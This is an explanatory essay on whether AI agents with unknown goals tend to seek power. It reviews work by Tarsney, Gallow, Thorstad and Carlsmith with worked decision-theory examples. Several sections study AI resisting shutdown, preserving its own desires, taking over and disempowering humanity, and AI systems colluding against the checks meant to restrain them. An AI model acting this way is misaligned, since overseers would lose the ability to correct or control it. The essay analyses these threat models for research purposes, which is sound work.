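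A far-sighted agent then prefers going right if the 0 is at A, prefers going left if it is at E or F, and is indifferent otherwise. Left is therefore preferred for twice as many goals as right. If instead a single state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, right is preferred for five times as many goals as left, because the agent has some chance of reaching any of B, C, D, E and F on that side. Counting goals ignores the size of the gain. In the first case, the agents that prefer left gain only 0.005 per step by going that way, whereas the agent with the 0 at A gains 1 per step by going right.

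### Choices as sets of lotteries

Tarsney asks how much of the prediction holds without assumptions about discounting or rewards that add up over time. The agent faces a finite decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and chance event until it reaches a final outcome. There are at least three possible outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice, which can include deciding by coin toss. Each strategy assigns a probability to every outcome, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery.

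Each branch of the tree is thus treated as the set of lotteries that the agent can obtain after taking it. The agent's utility function gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the agent values a lottery by its expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. It takes whichever branch contains the best lottery. Tarsney acknowledges that this is a substantive assumption about rationality, and is sceptical of arguments that training or competition must eventually produce such agents.

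Only final outcomes matter in this model, so passing through X on the way to Z carries no penalty. If arriving late matters, "Z, one step late" has to be a separate outcome, and the northern branch no longer includes every outcome that the north-eastern one does.

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by supposing that a random process generates the agent's utility function. The process must meet three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change a utility function's probability, which is the same symmetry that defines an orbit. Every region of possible utility functions with non-zero volume must have a positive probability. The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero. The utilities need not be uniformly distributed or independent.

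Tarsney then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a ranking of branches. A ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two branches is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. An agent with two equally good options picks one at random. To qualify, a ranking must meet its definition for every process that satisfies the three conditions, not only for uniform utilities.

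### Four meanings of "more power"

Having more power, in this framework, means being able to bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways.

| Definition | The first branch gives more power than the second if | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the second offers, and more | strict |
| Interiority | the second's lotteries all lie inside the first's set, away from its edge | absolute |
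| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after some relabelling of the second's outcomes | weak |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after some relabelling of the second's outcomes | strict |

When one branch includes every option in another, an agent loses nothing by taking the larger branch. For example, if one branch offers two outcomes and another offers those two and a third, an agent that likes the third outcome best, as a third of random agents do, takes the larger branch. The others are indifferent and choose between the branches with equal probability, so the larger branch attracts 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of agents. The general proof is similar. For any extra lottery, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, and so do all utility functions close enough to that one. The random process gives this group a positive probability, which makes the larger branch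 the likelier choice.

Interiority makes this tendency a near-certainty. With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the sure outcomes, and the lotteries on a branch form a region of the triangle. Interiority means that one branch's region lies entirely inside another's, so the outer region includes every lottery close to the agent's favourite in the inner one. Some of these shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes does better with the outer region, whatever its goal. Tarsney suggests that an all-purpose resource such as money or energy might expand an agent's lotteries in this way, but admits that this is a considerable idealisation.

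Inclusion and interiority have different implications for how much risk an agent will take to get the larger set. Suppose an agent can get an expected utility of 0.6 from the smaller set and 0.8 from the larger one, but trying for the larger set carries some risk of an outcome worth 0. The agent will try if that risk is below 25%. Under interiority, every agent with a non-trivial goal will accept some risk, though perhaps a tiny one, whereas under inclusion alone an agent with no use for the extra lotteries will accept none.

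One real option rarely contains another, so Tarsney also considers branches where one would contain the other if the outcomes were relabelled, though the guarantee is weaker for these. In his example, one branch gives a fixed lottery with chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) for the first, second and third outcomes. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with chances (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the fixed lottery into the first of these, so the second branch has more power in the permuted sense.

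Yet a random agent is no more likely to take the branch with the extra lottery than the fixed lottery. Every lottery gives the third outcome a chance of 1/6, so the choice depends only on which of the first two outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that prefers the first takes the fixed lottery, and one that prefers the second takes the other branch. By symmetry, these preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have taken that branch without it.

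Permuted interiority rules out such useless additions. For example, the pair could be replaced with the single lottery of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, with the agent able to move up to 0.03 of probability from any outcome to any other. To an agent with utilities of 0.5, 0.48 and 0, the fixed lottery is worth 0.41. On the other branch, it can move 0.03 from the third outcome to the first and get about 0.42, so it switches to that branch. Other agents that were close to indifferent now also tend to prefer the adjustable branch, which makes that branch strictly likelier. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 still takes the fixed lottery, which is worth 0.5 to it against about 0.36, so convergence isn't absolute.

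### Why no ranking covers every choice

All four definitions leave many pairs of branches unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 proves that this is unavoidable, because no ranking that compares every pair of branches is even weakly convergent. One problematic pair is enough for the proof, and three outcomes are enough to illustrate it.

On the first branch, the agent removes one of three outcomes of its choice, leaving each of the other two with a probability of 1/2. On the second, it raises the probability of one outcome of its choice to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, can guarantee a utility of 1 by removing the bad outcome, but raising a good outcome gives it an expected utility of 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, has an expected utility of at most 1/2 if it removes an outcome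 and 3/5 if it raises its favourite.

Rearranging the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change these preferences, because the agent can choose which outcome to remove or raise. Almost all agents remove an outcome if the random process nearly always generates agents that are easy to please, and almost all raise one if it nearly always generates agents that are hard to please. Both processes can satisfy Tarsney's three conditions, provided they leave a small probability for every other kind of utility function. A complete ranking would have to rank the two branches equally or put one above the other, and either way one of the processes would contradict it.

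The preference of an agent between these extremes depends on how much it values the middle outcome. Let the best outcome have a utility of 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m. Removing the worst outcome is worth (1 + m)/2, and making the best outcome more likely is worth 3/5 + m/5. The two are equal when m is 1/3, and the agent prefers removal when m is higher. If all three utilities are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the middle one is equally likely to lie anywhere between the other two, so two thirds of agents prefer removal. That fraction depends on the distribution.

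A numerical measure of power may not settle the matter. Tarsney considers measuring power by taking the highest probability the agent can give each event, meaning each set of outcomes, and averaging over all events. The table applies this measure and some earlier ones to the two branches.

| Measure | Remove an outcome | Raise an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 3 | 3 |
| Empowerment | 0.58 bits | 0.21 bits |
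| Average highest probability of an event | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Average best expected utility, uniform utilities | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility if easy to please | 1 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility if hard to please | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Mobility doesn't distinguish between the branches, and the next three measures all rank removing an outcome higher. An observer who relied on any of those three would still be wrong about every agent that is hard to please. Such an agent wants the power to make one outcome likelier, while the measures give more weight to the power to prevent one, so its choice is not a mistake or a sacrifice of power for something else.

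Tarsney describes other goals that call for different kinds of power. An agent that finds all but a few outcomes about equally good will want control over those few. An agent that divides outcomes into a good half and a bad half will want to secure an outcome in the good half and won't care much which one. Tarsney concludes that a definition of power that ignores how agents get their goals must either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

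### Nearly absolute power

Absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is better for an agent than almost any other situation. The agent can have its favourite outcome, so no alternative has a higher expected utility. The agent that is easy to please gains nothing from absolute power if it can already remove the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please gains 0.4 over the better of the two branches.

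Tarsney doubts that any agent will ever have absolute power, but the argument doesn't require it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive to an agent that maximises expected utility, because expected utility changes continuously with the lotteries available. For example, an agent that can bring about any outcome with a probability of 99% gets at least 99% of the utility of its favourite outcome.

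Whether an agent should seek power depends on how well it expects to do otherwise. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent, failure 0, and not trying v. The agent should try only if its chance of success is greater than v. If v is 0.1, a chance of 11% is enough, but if v is 0.95, the chance must be above 95%. Tarsney therefore makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good or who would lose a lot by seeking power. He would most like to see calculations for agents that have a limited chance of success and would lose a lot by failing, but these would require well-founded assumptions about the agents' goals and the risks they face.

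An agent may also be averse to seeking power itself, regardless of what it could do with that power. If this aversion can be arbitrarily strong, no form of power is absolutely convergent. Tarsney thinks weaker forms of convergence might still hold, since an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power-seeking than an attraction to it. But he leaves the question for another paper and does not argue that real AI systems will have goals that are close to random.

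The argument that future AI systems are likely to seek power is strongest if their capabilities are so superior that they have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It is much weaker if they live in a world like today's human one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power. Pursuing power in such a world usually carries great risks and rules out some attractive lives, such as a quiet and carefree private one.

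Other agents matter too, although absolute power in Tarsney's sense doesn't always come at their expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, which gives every one of them absolute power over the order. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one of them could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't block it.

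## Whether counting possible goals predicts what an agent will do

An observer who concludes that an agent will probably take an action because most goals favour it is treating the agent's goal as a random draw from the goals that were counted. An online post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, sets out the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and nobody has a strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. This works for a shuffled pack of cards, because shuffling makes every card equally likely and everyone agrees on what counts as one card. But people can disagree about whether every goal is equally likely and what counts as one goal.

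### How finely to divide the outcomes

In the fork, a far-sighted agent goes right with probability 3/4 because B, C and D have three of the four independently drawn rewards. But suppose B, C and D are rooms that differ only in their wallpaper, which the agent doesn't care about. All three then have the same reward, so the agent compares just two random numbers, and the chance that right is optimal falls to 1/2. If the agent cares about the difference between B and the other two but not between C and D, the chance is 2/3.

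The rewards on the right can also be partly correlated. Suppose all four rewards follow the same normal distribution and A's is independent of the rest. Right is then optimal about 67% of the time if the three rewards on the right have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, 58% if the correlation is 0.9, and 52% if it is 0.99.

An observer can also divide A more finely. If A is three places that the agent can choose between and values independently, while the rooms on the right are all the same to it, the chance of going right is 1/4. The chance for the same building can therefore be 3/4, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on which differences the agent cares about.

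The orbit argument doesn't assume independent rewards, so none of this contradicts it. Take a reward function that gives 0.9 to A and 0.5 to each room on the right. Its orbit has four members, and right is better in the three that move the 0.9 to B, C or D. But an agent with any of those three goals cares which room on the right it ends up in. An observer who knows that the agent is indifferent between those rooms can rule out all three, and left is better in the one that remains. The theorem is still true, because it is about the whole orbit, including the members the observer has ruled out.

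A defender of the prediction can answer that real options rarely differ only in details like wallpaper. Agents with different goals, for example, would spend money on different things. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which differences agents care about, and counting states can't establish it.

### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are drawn at random and asks what follows. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. Those desires assign a number to each of finitely many "worlds", or complete ways for things to turn out, and Sia always takes the act with the highest expected utility.

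Gallow samples the numbers under three conditions. Every world's number has the same expected value. Each number is as likely to exceed that value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. And knowing how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't help predict how much it likes the others.

Most of Gallow's results also require that no world can result from two different acts, because each world includes a record of what Sia did. He calls such choices grand-world decisions. He considers them more realistic because an agent that loves calculating digits of pi might not want to pause to seize resources, and a model shouldn't exclude that possibility from the start.

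In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act. If a set of desires favours the first act, reflecting each world's number about the average gives a set that favours the second. For example, a world 3 points above the average ends up 3 points below. The reflected desires are just as probable as the originals.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose each world's utility is drawn from a normal distribution. If an act leads to one world for certain, its expected utility varies as much as a single draw. If it leads to any of four worlds with equal chances, its expected utility is the average of four draws and varies only half as much. The best of several acts tends to have an unusually high expected utility, which is more common when expected utility varies more. Sia is therefore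 biased towards acts that leave less to chance, though it is also more likely to rank such an act last.

This bias is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%. If the outcomes of two acts are certain and the third leads to any of four worlds, the probabilities are 36%, 36% and 28%. Gallow proves that, in a grand-world decision with n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts. No act has a probability above 50%, because each beats any single rival only half the time.

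Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. If Sia improved its own thinking, it might leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what a cleverer version of itself would decide.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Gallow finds a second bias, towards desire preservation. In a simple case, Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can choose whichever it now prefers of "keep and get a" and "keep and get b", whereas changing them is certain to lead to "change and get a". If the values Sia now assigns to these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better option with probability 2/3.

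Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but not all. For example, pressing a button might help an agent reach its goal but also change that goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In Gallow's game "Take or Wait?", Sia can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. If there are ten prizes and Sia's desires for them are independent, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being the best, so Sia waits on the first day with 90% probability. This first choice has the same structure as the fork, but with nine outcomes on the right instead of three.

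Gallow reaches this result for two kinds of agent. A resolute agent chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Nine of the ten plans in this game begin by waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and works backwards, so it compares the first prize with the best of the others. Both kinds of agent wait in this game unless the first prize is their favourite, but in other games the size of the bias can differ between them.

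Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that random goals tend to favour keeping options open, but he denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or power. Suppose an agent, Sia, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, up to a limit of ten rounds. Sia then has eleven possible plans, one for each number of rounds it might be willing to play, from zero to ten. Ten of the eleven begin with roulette, so a resolute Sia that is equally likely to choose any plan has a 91% chance of risking its life at the first step. Playing makes more choices possible later, but Sia may die before it reaches them.

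Like the fork, this example depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Surviving after two rounds and surviving after three count as unrelated outcomes, each with a separate chance of being Sia's favourite. If Sia cares only about whether it ends up alive, it takes the safe option whenever it prefers living, which is half the time under Gallow's conditions. There is still no bias towards survival, but the 91% figure no longer holds.

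### When the biases conflict

An action that opens up more choices can also make the results of each choice harder to predict. Gallow's first and third biases then favour different actions. Suppose going left lets Sia choose between two certain outcomes, and going right lets it choose between three plans. If the three plans also have certain outcomes, Sia goes right 60% of the time, because each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite and three of them are on the right. If each plan instead leads to any of four separate worlds with equal probability, Sia goes right about 44% of the time. With a hundred worlds per plan, it goes right about 29% of the time. Going right still offers more plans, but the value of each plan is an average over so many worlds that it is rarely much higher than that of a typical world.

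Gallow applies this to the fear that a superintelligent agent would exterminate humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to remove them would depend on how they responded, which might be very hard to predict. People might threaten to cut off the agent's future choices, but like other deliberating agents, they also tend to give it more decisions to make. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also warns that an outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either.

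### Single acts and long plans

Gallow posted a draft of the paper online, and the researcher Jeremy Gillen objected that its result about two acts is the wrong one for testing instrumental convergence. Their exchange appears in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*. Gillen imagines an agent that has a million steps to alter the world. One plan is to make a million small edits. Another is to improve its technology first, then make 999,999 larger edits. Gillen accepts that random desires are equally likely to favour either plan. But he argues that nearly all the best plans could still begin by improving technology, which is what people mean when they call it a convergent goal.

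A smaller example lets us check the arithmetic. An agent starts at 0 on a number line and has ten turns. On each turn it can move one step left, move one step right or stand still. On the first turn only, it can instead improve its legs, after which every move covers ten steps. The agent can finish at any integer from −10 to 10 without the improvement, or at any multiple of ten from −90 to 90 with it.

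Suppose the agent wants to finish as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be any whole number from −90 to 90. Improving its legs is strictly better for 150 of the 181 targets, or 83%, because most targets are too far away to reach with ordinary legs. But improving its legs doesn't lead to more plans, since each of the four possible first actions leaves three choices on each of the nine remaining turns.

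Gallow's sampling gives a different answer because it doesn't make neighbouring positions similarly attractive. The agent can reach 37 final positions: 16 only with the improvement, 18 only without it, and three either way. If it values each final position independently, the improvement has no advantage. If it values each complete history independently, as in a grand-world decision, all four first actions are equally likely to be best, so the improvement is best only 25% of the time.

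Gillen is therefore right about what Gallow's result for pairs of plans can establish. Gillen's objection also shows that the number of plans matters less than whether an agent wants roughly the same thing from similar worlds. Agents with such goals will often value a tool that can change the world a lot. Gillen had these goals in mind, and Gallow's third condition rules them out.

In reply, Gallow stood by his proof but said he wasn't confident about what random desires would favour in Gillen's environment. He thought plans that seek power might be more numerous but also less predictable, and found it hard to say which effect would be stronger. He told another critic that anyone who rejects his way of sampling desires should say which distribution to use instead. That is a fair demand, but independence is hard to treat as the neutral choice on the number line, because it assumes that an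 agent which likes finishing at 50 has no particular reason to like 49.

### From helpful to catastrophic

An advantage for most goals may still not be worth pursuing. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him to achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might fail. Thorstad builds on this distinction and separates three claims:

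- Goal realisation: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that predictions of catastrophe need the last claim, but the usual arguments establish something closer to the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice one for a large gain in another.

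The obvious reply is that Thorstad has scruples, which an AI system with a random goal would lack if it gave no weight to human welfare. This reply is strong if the agent's goals really are random. For systems that people have designed and trained, Thorstad answers that some misalignment is likely but that catastrophe requires a severe kind. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but has no reason to disempower anyone. The danger comes from a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or values some other goal so highly that it outweighs everything else.

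Thorstad also questions the move from Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown to their conjecture about resources. He says that avoiding shutdown matters to the argument mainly as an answer to people who think we could simply switch a dangerous system off, and that it isn't evidence that the system is pursuing anything dangerous. One can reply that even an otherwise harmless agent would be a problem if it resisted shutdown, because its designers couldn't correct its mistakes. But that problem falls well short of permanent disempowerment unless the agent also gains by taking control from people.

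### Dreamland

At the junction in Turner and colleagues' paper, one exit leads to a dead end that can represent shutdown. Thorstad replaces this dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave the network. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options down either corridor. The theorem used to show that shutdown is unattractive then implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as taking either corridor.

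The effect can be very large. Suppose Dreamland has 96 states, the agent can stay in any of them, and all rewards are drawn independently from one distribution. The agent could spend time in only four other states in the long run, so the highest of the 100 rewards is in Dreamland 96% of the time. A far-sighted agent enters Dreamland at least that often, whereas it enters the original dead end at most 25% of the time.

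Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defenders with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states are and value them all about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this answer, but it means giving up the method of counting. If 96 versions of counting sheep should get no more weight than one shutdown state, we can't use the number of states outside shutdown to predict how likely an agent is to avoid it.

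The best response is to take the second course and defend the prediction on other grounds. Many goals depend on differences between states outside shutdown, such as how many paperclips exist or who is alive, while few depend on differences between sheep-counting states. On this view, an agent with a goal in the outside world has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, however many sheep it could count there. Dreamland would therefore be a poor safety measure against a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. This response keeps much of the original worry, but it requires a substantive assumption about what agents care about, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

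### Permuting an agent's values

Thorstad's other objection is that swapping an agent's values between outcomes tells us little about the agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down if it can. It acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of them would favour another state.

He illustrates this with a person who could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping has the highest value in only six of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four outcomes. With 99 possible crimes instead of three, it would have the highest value in 1% of the possible assignments. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make the person more likely to commit one, because a decent upbringing doesn't produce random values.

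A defender can say that the count is only meant as a starting estimate for an agent whose values we don't know, and that the worry is that slightly different training could have produced different values. Thorstad replies that an agent able to learn morality, even imperfectly, wouldn't easily have ended up with just any permutation. He reports that when he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give people tumours for research and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer like this is good evidence that a model understands what people value, but weaker evidence about what it would do as an agent with real power, because an agent can understand a value without sharing it.

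The more promising reply is to count only the goals that training doesn't rule out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, swap rewards only where this doesn't change what the agent received during training. This excludes goals that training would have corrected, such as a preference for robbery in someone who had often been punished for it. Thorstad's objection then applies only to the remaining goals. It still has some force there, because training may be more likely to produce some of them than others even if all fit the training data equally well.

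### Predicting from the agent's own situation

In the second essay of a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith proposes comparing all of an agent's reasons and options as an alternative to counting goals. Knowing that some part of the agent's motivation gives it a reason to seek power is not enough. He thinks people often appeal to instrumental convergence too vaguely, as he says he did in earlier work.

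He lists three sets of prerequisites for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways nobody intended. To meet the agency prerequisites, the system must be able to make plans, its plans must drive its behaviour, and it must carry them out coherently and consider a plan that involves going rogue. To meet the motivation prerequisites, it must care about some consequences of its actions and look far enough ahead to gain power and use it. A system that must finish a coding task in ten minutes might benefit from more computing power but may not have time to steal any.

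The incentive prerequisites concern whether seeking power is the better choice overall. Carlsmith compares the agent's best rogue option with its best alternative, taking account of the chance of success and four other factors:

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good the best non-rogue option is for the agent |
| Ambition | How much it values the power it would get by succeeding |
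| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way |
| Failure aversion | How much it wants to avoid trying and failing |

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and she would have to live on the run afterwards. Suppose a successful theft is worth 100 to her, minus 30 for her scruples about lying and stealing, while failure is worth −80 and her present job 20. At even odds the attempt is worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 80 = −5, which is less than her job is worth, so she stays. She would need a chance of success above two thirds before she would try. Without her scruples the threshold would be 56%, and with her scruples and a job worth 40 it would be 80%.

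Nearly every employee has a use for $10 million, so the share of possible goals that the money would help with is close to 100%, both at a company where theft is easy and at one where it is hopeless. Carlsmith's factors distinguish the two companies. They also suggest several ways to prevent theft, including better security, better working conditions and employees who think stealing is wrong. Carlsmith divides such measures for AI systems into shaping a system's goals and shaping what it can do, and expects a mixture of both to remain useful.

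The drawback of Carlsmith's comparison is that it requires much more information, including at least rough estimates of what the agent wants, what it can do and what would happen if it failed. He thinks the systems companies build for long, complicated tasks will by default meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, but he finds the case for the incentive prerequisites much less clear.

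The comparison is simpler if a system could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. It would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a route its inhibitions allowed. Only ambition and satisfaction would then matter, so the system would only need to prefer having taken over to its best alternative. A weak form of instrumental convergence is enough for that, much as Tarsney found for nearly absolute power.

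Carlsmith thinks that if AI capabilities advanced very quickly, it is disturbingly plausible but far from certain that the first superintelligent system would have such an advantage. Somewhat weaker systems would already exist, and people could have used them to improve security and monitoring. Rival projects might also have powerful systems of their own. But relying on other AI systems as a check is also risky, because they might cooperate with the one they are meant to restrain.

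## When giving up options is the best choice

Carlsmith's comparison depends on how much an agent would gain from more power and what it would have to give up or risk to get it. In some simple settings, economists and decision theorists can calculate both. An option is often worth something to an agent that will learn more before choosing. But keeping the option can mean sacrificing more than it is worth, in which case the best choice is to give it up.

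### Information that costs nothing

Suppose an agent can go straight to any of the four final states in the fork but doesn't know their rewards. If it picks one blindly, it gets 1/2 per step on average. If it can look at A's reward first, it can take A when that reward is above 1/2 and pick another state otherwise, which raises the average to 5/8. If it can look at all four rewards, it can take the highest, which averages 4/5. Looking at all four rewards therefore adds 0.3 per step over picking blindly, but it would add nothing for an agent that had already committed to one state.

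The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never does worse, in expectation, by collecting free information before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and to a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. The proof is short. Whatever the agent observes, the act that then looks best has at least as high an expected utility as the act it would have chosen without looking. Averaging over the possible observations e gives

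average over e of ( max over a of EU(a | e) ) ≥ max over a of EU(a),

where EU(a) is the expected utility of act a, and EU(a | e) is its expected utility once the agent has observed e. The left side is strictly larger if there is some chance that the observation will make a different act better.

The theorem applies only when looking uses no resources and doesn't affect how well any act turns out. The agent must also have precise probabilities and update them in the standard way. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible decision rules, the result doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that puts the chance of rain somewhere between 20% and 60%.

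### Preferring a longer menu

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Kreps assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and allowed two menus together to be strictly better than either alone. The theorem also assumes that if adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a longer version of that menu doesn't either. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they were unsure of their future tastes and valued a menu by adding up how good its best item would be under each taste they might have.

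A diner has a 60% chance of wanting fish tonight and a 40% chance of wanting steak. The dish they turn out to want is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 4. A menu with only fish is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, a menu with only steak is worth 6.4, and a menu with both is worth 10. Adding steak to the fish menu is therefore worth 2.4 to this diner, but it would be worth nothing to a diner who is certain to want fish.

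Kreps's way of valuing menus closely resembles POWER, which averages the best an agent could do across many possible goals. But Kreps sums over tastes that the chooser might turn out to have, while POWER can include goals that only an outside observer considers possible. So if an agent already knows its goal and its environment perfectly, the POWER of its position gives it no reason to stay flexible.

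### Waiting before an irreversible act

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses irreversible acts, such as clearing an ancient forest. Henry worked on the same problem at the same time. If people may later learn more about the forest's value, conserving it for now has an advantage that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call the value of learning during such a delay "quasi-option value".

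In an example from Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), a project costs 1 and brings in either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Starting now has an expected gain of 2 − 1 = 1. An agent that waits one period learns whether the project will succeed and starts only if it will, for a gain of 3. This happens half the time, so with a discount factor of γ, waiting is worth 1.5γ. The agent should wait if γ is above 2/3 and start now if it is below.

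The agent would get γ of that 1.5γ by starting the same project a period later without learning anything. The other γ/2 is the quasi-option value, which comes from avoiding a loss of 1 half the time. Without the chance to learn, an impatient agent would always start at once. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise notes that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty.

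Waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD chapter's example is global warming, where delaying emissions controls avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Advice to keep options open doesn't settle this choice, because acting and waiting each close off something. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* presents results suggesting that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but it also finds that the effect doesn't hold for decision makers who are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

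The value of keeping options open may also be modest. The OECD chapter describes work by Bulte and colleagues, who estimated quasi-option value for tropical forests in Costa Rica. It justified conserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much weight to give the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### Putting a price on the larger side

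The fork shows how quickly a price can cancel the advantage of having more options. Suppose the agent again knows all the rewards, but living on the right costs it c per step. A far-sighted agent goes right only if the best of B, C and D beats A by more than c. If A's reward is x, this has a probability of 1 − (x + c)³ when x is below 1 − c, and it is impossible when x is higher. Averaging over x, the chance that right is optimal comes to

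3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

With c at 0.1, the chance is 65%. At 0.25 it is almost exactly 50%, and at 0.5 it is about 27%.

For any positive penalty c for going right, adding final states there can't raise the chance that going right is optimal to 1 − c. With n final states on the right, the chance is n/(n + 1) − c + cⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), so with a penalty of 0.5 and a thousand final states, it is only 49.9%. No reward exceeds 1, so an agent whose reward at A is above 0.5 can't gain by going right. This limit depends on the rewards having a maximum. If they followed a normal distribution, enough extra states would outweigh any fixed penalty.

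The penalty c has a different effect on an agent that must pick a side before it knows the rewards and learns them only on arrival. Going right is then worth 3/4 − c on average, and going left is worth 1/2. The wider choice is therefore worth 0.25 per step to this agent, so it always goes right if c is below 0.25 and always goes left if c is above it.

Whether the agent loses reward once or at every step also matters. With γ at 0.99, a single toll of 25 lowers the discounted return about as much as losing 0.25 at every step. Theorem 6.13 can't show whether an agent with γ below 1 would accept the toll, because the theorem is about long-run average reward, which a single loss doesn't change, however large.

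### Cashing in a financial option

In finance, a call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put option is the right to sell one at a fixed price. Holders of some options can exercise this right at any time before it expires, but only once, so they have to decide when to use it. In simple markets, arithmetic is enough to find the best time.

Suppose a share costs 60 today and will cost either 72 or 48 one period from now. The share pays no dividend, and anyone can lend or borrow at 5% interest for the period. A call with a strike of 50 that expires at the end of the period will be worth 22 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. A trader can get the same results by buying 22/24 of a share for 55 and borrowing 41.90 of that. The holding will then be worth 66 or 44, and the trader will owe 44, which leaves the same 22 or nothing. Since this costs 13.10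 of the trader's own money, the call must also be worth 13.10 today, whatever anyone thinks the chances of a rise are.

A shortcut for this calculation uses the risk-neutral probability q, at which the share would grow, on average, at the rate of interest. Solving 72q + 48(1 − q) = 63 gives q = 0.625. The call is then worth 0.625 × 22 / 1.05 = 13.10. Exercising it today yields only 60 − 50 = 10, so the holder should keep it.

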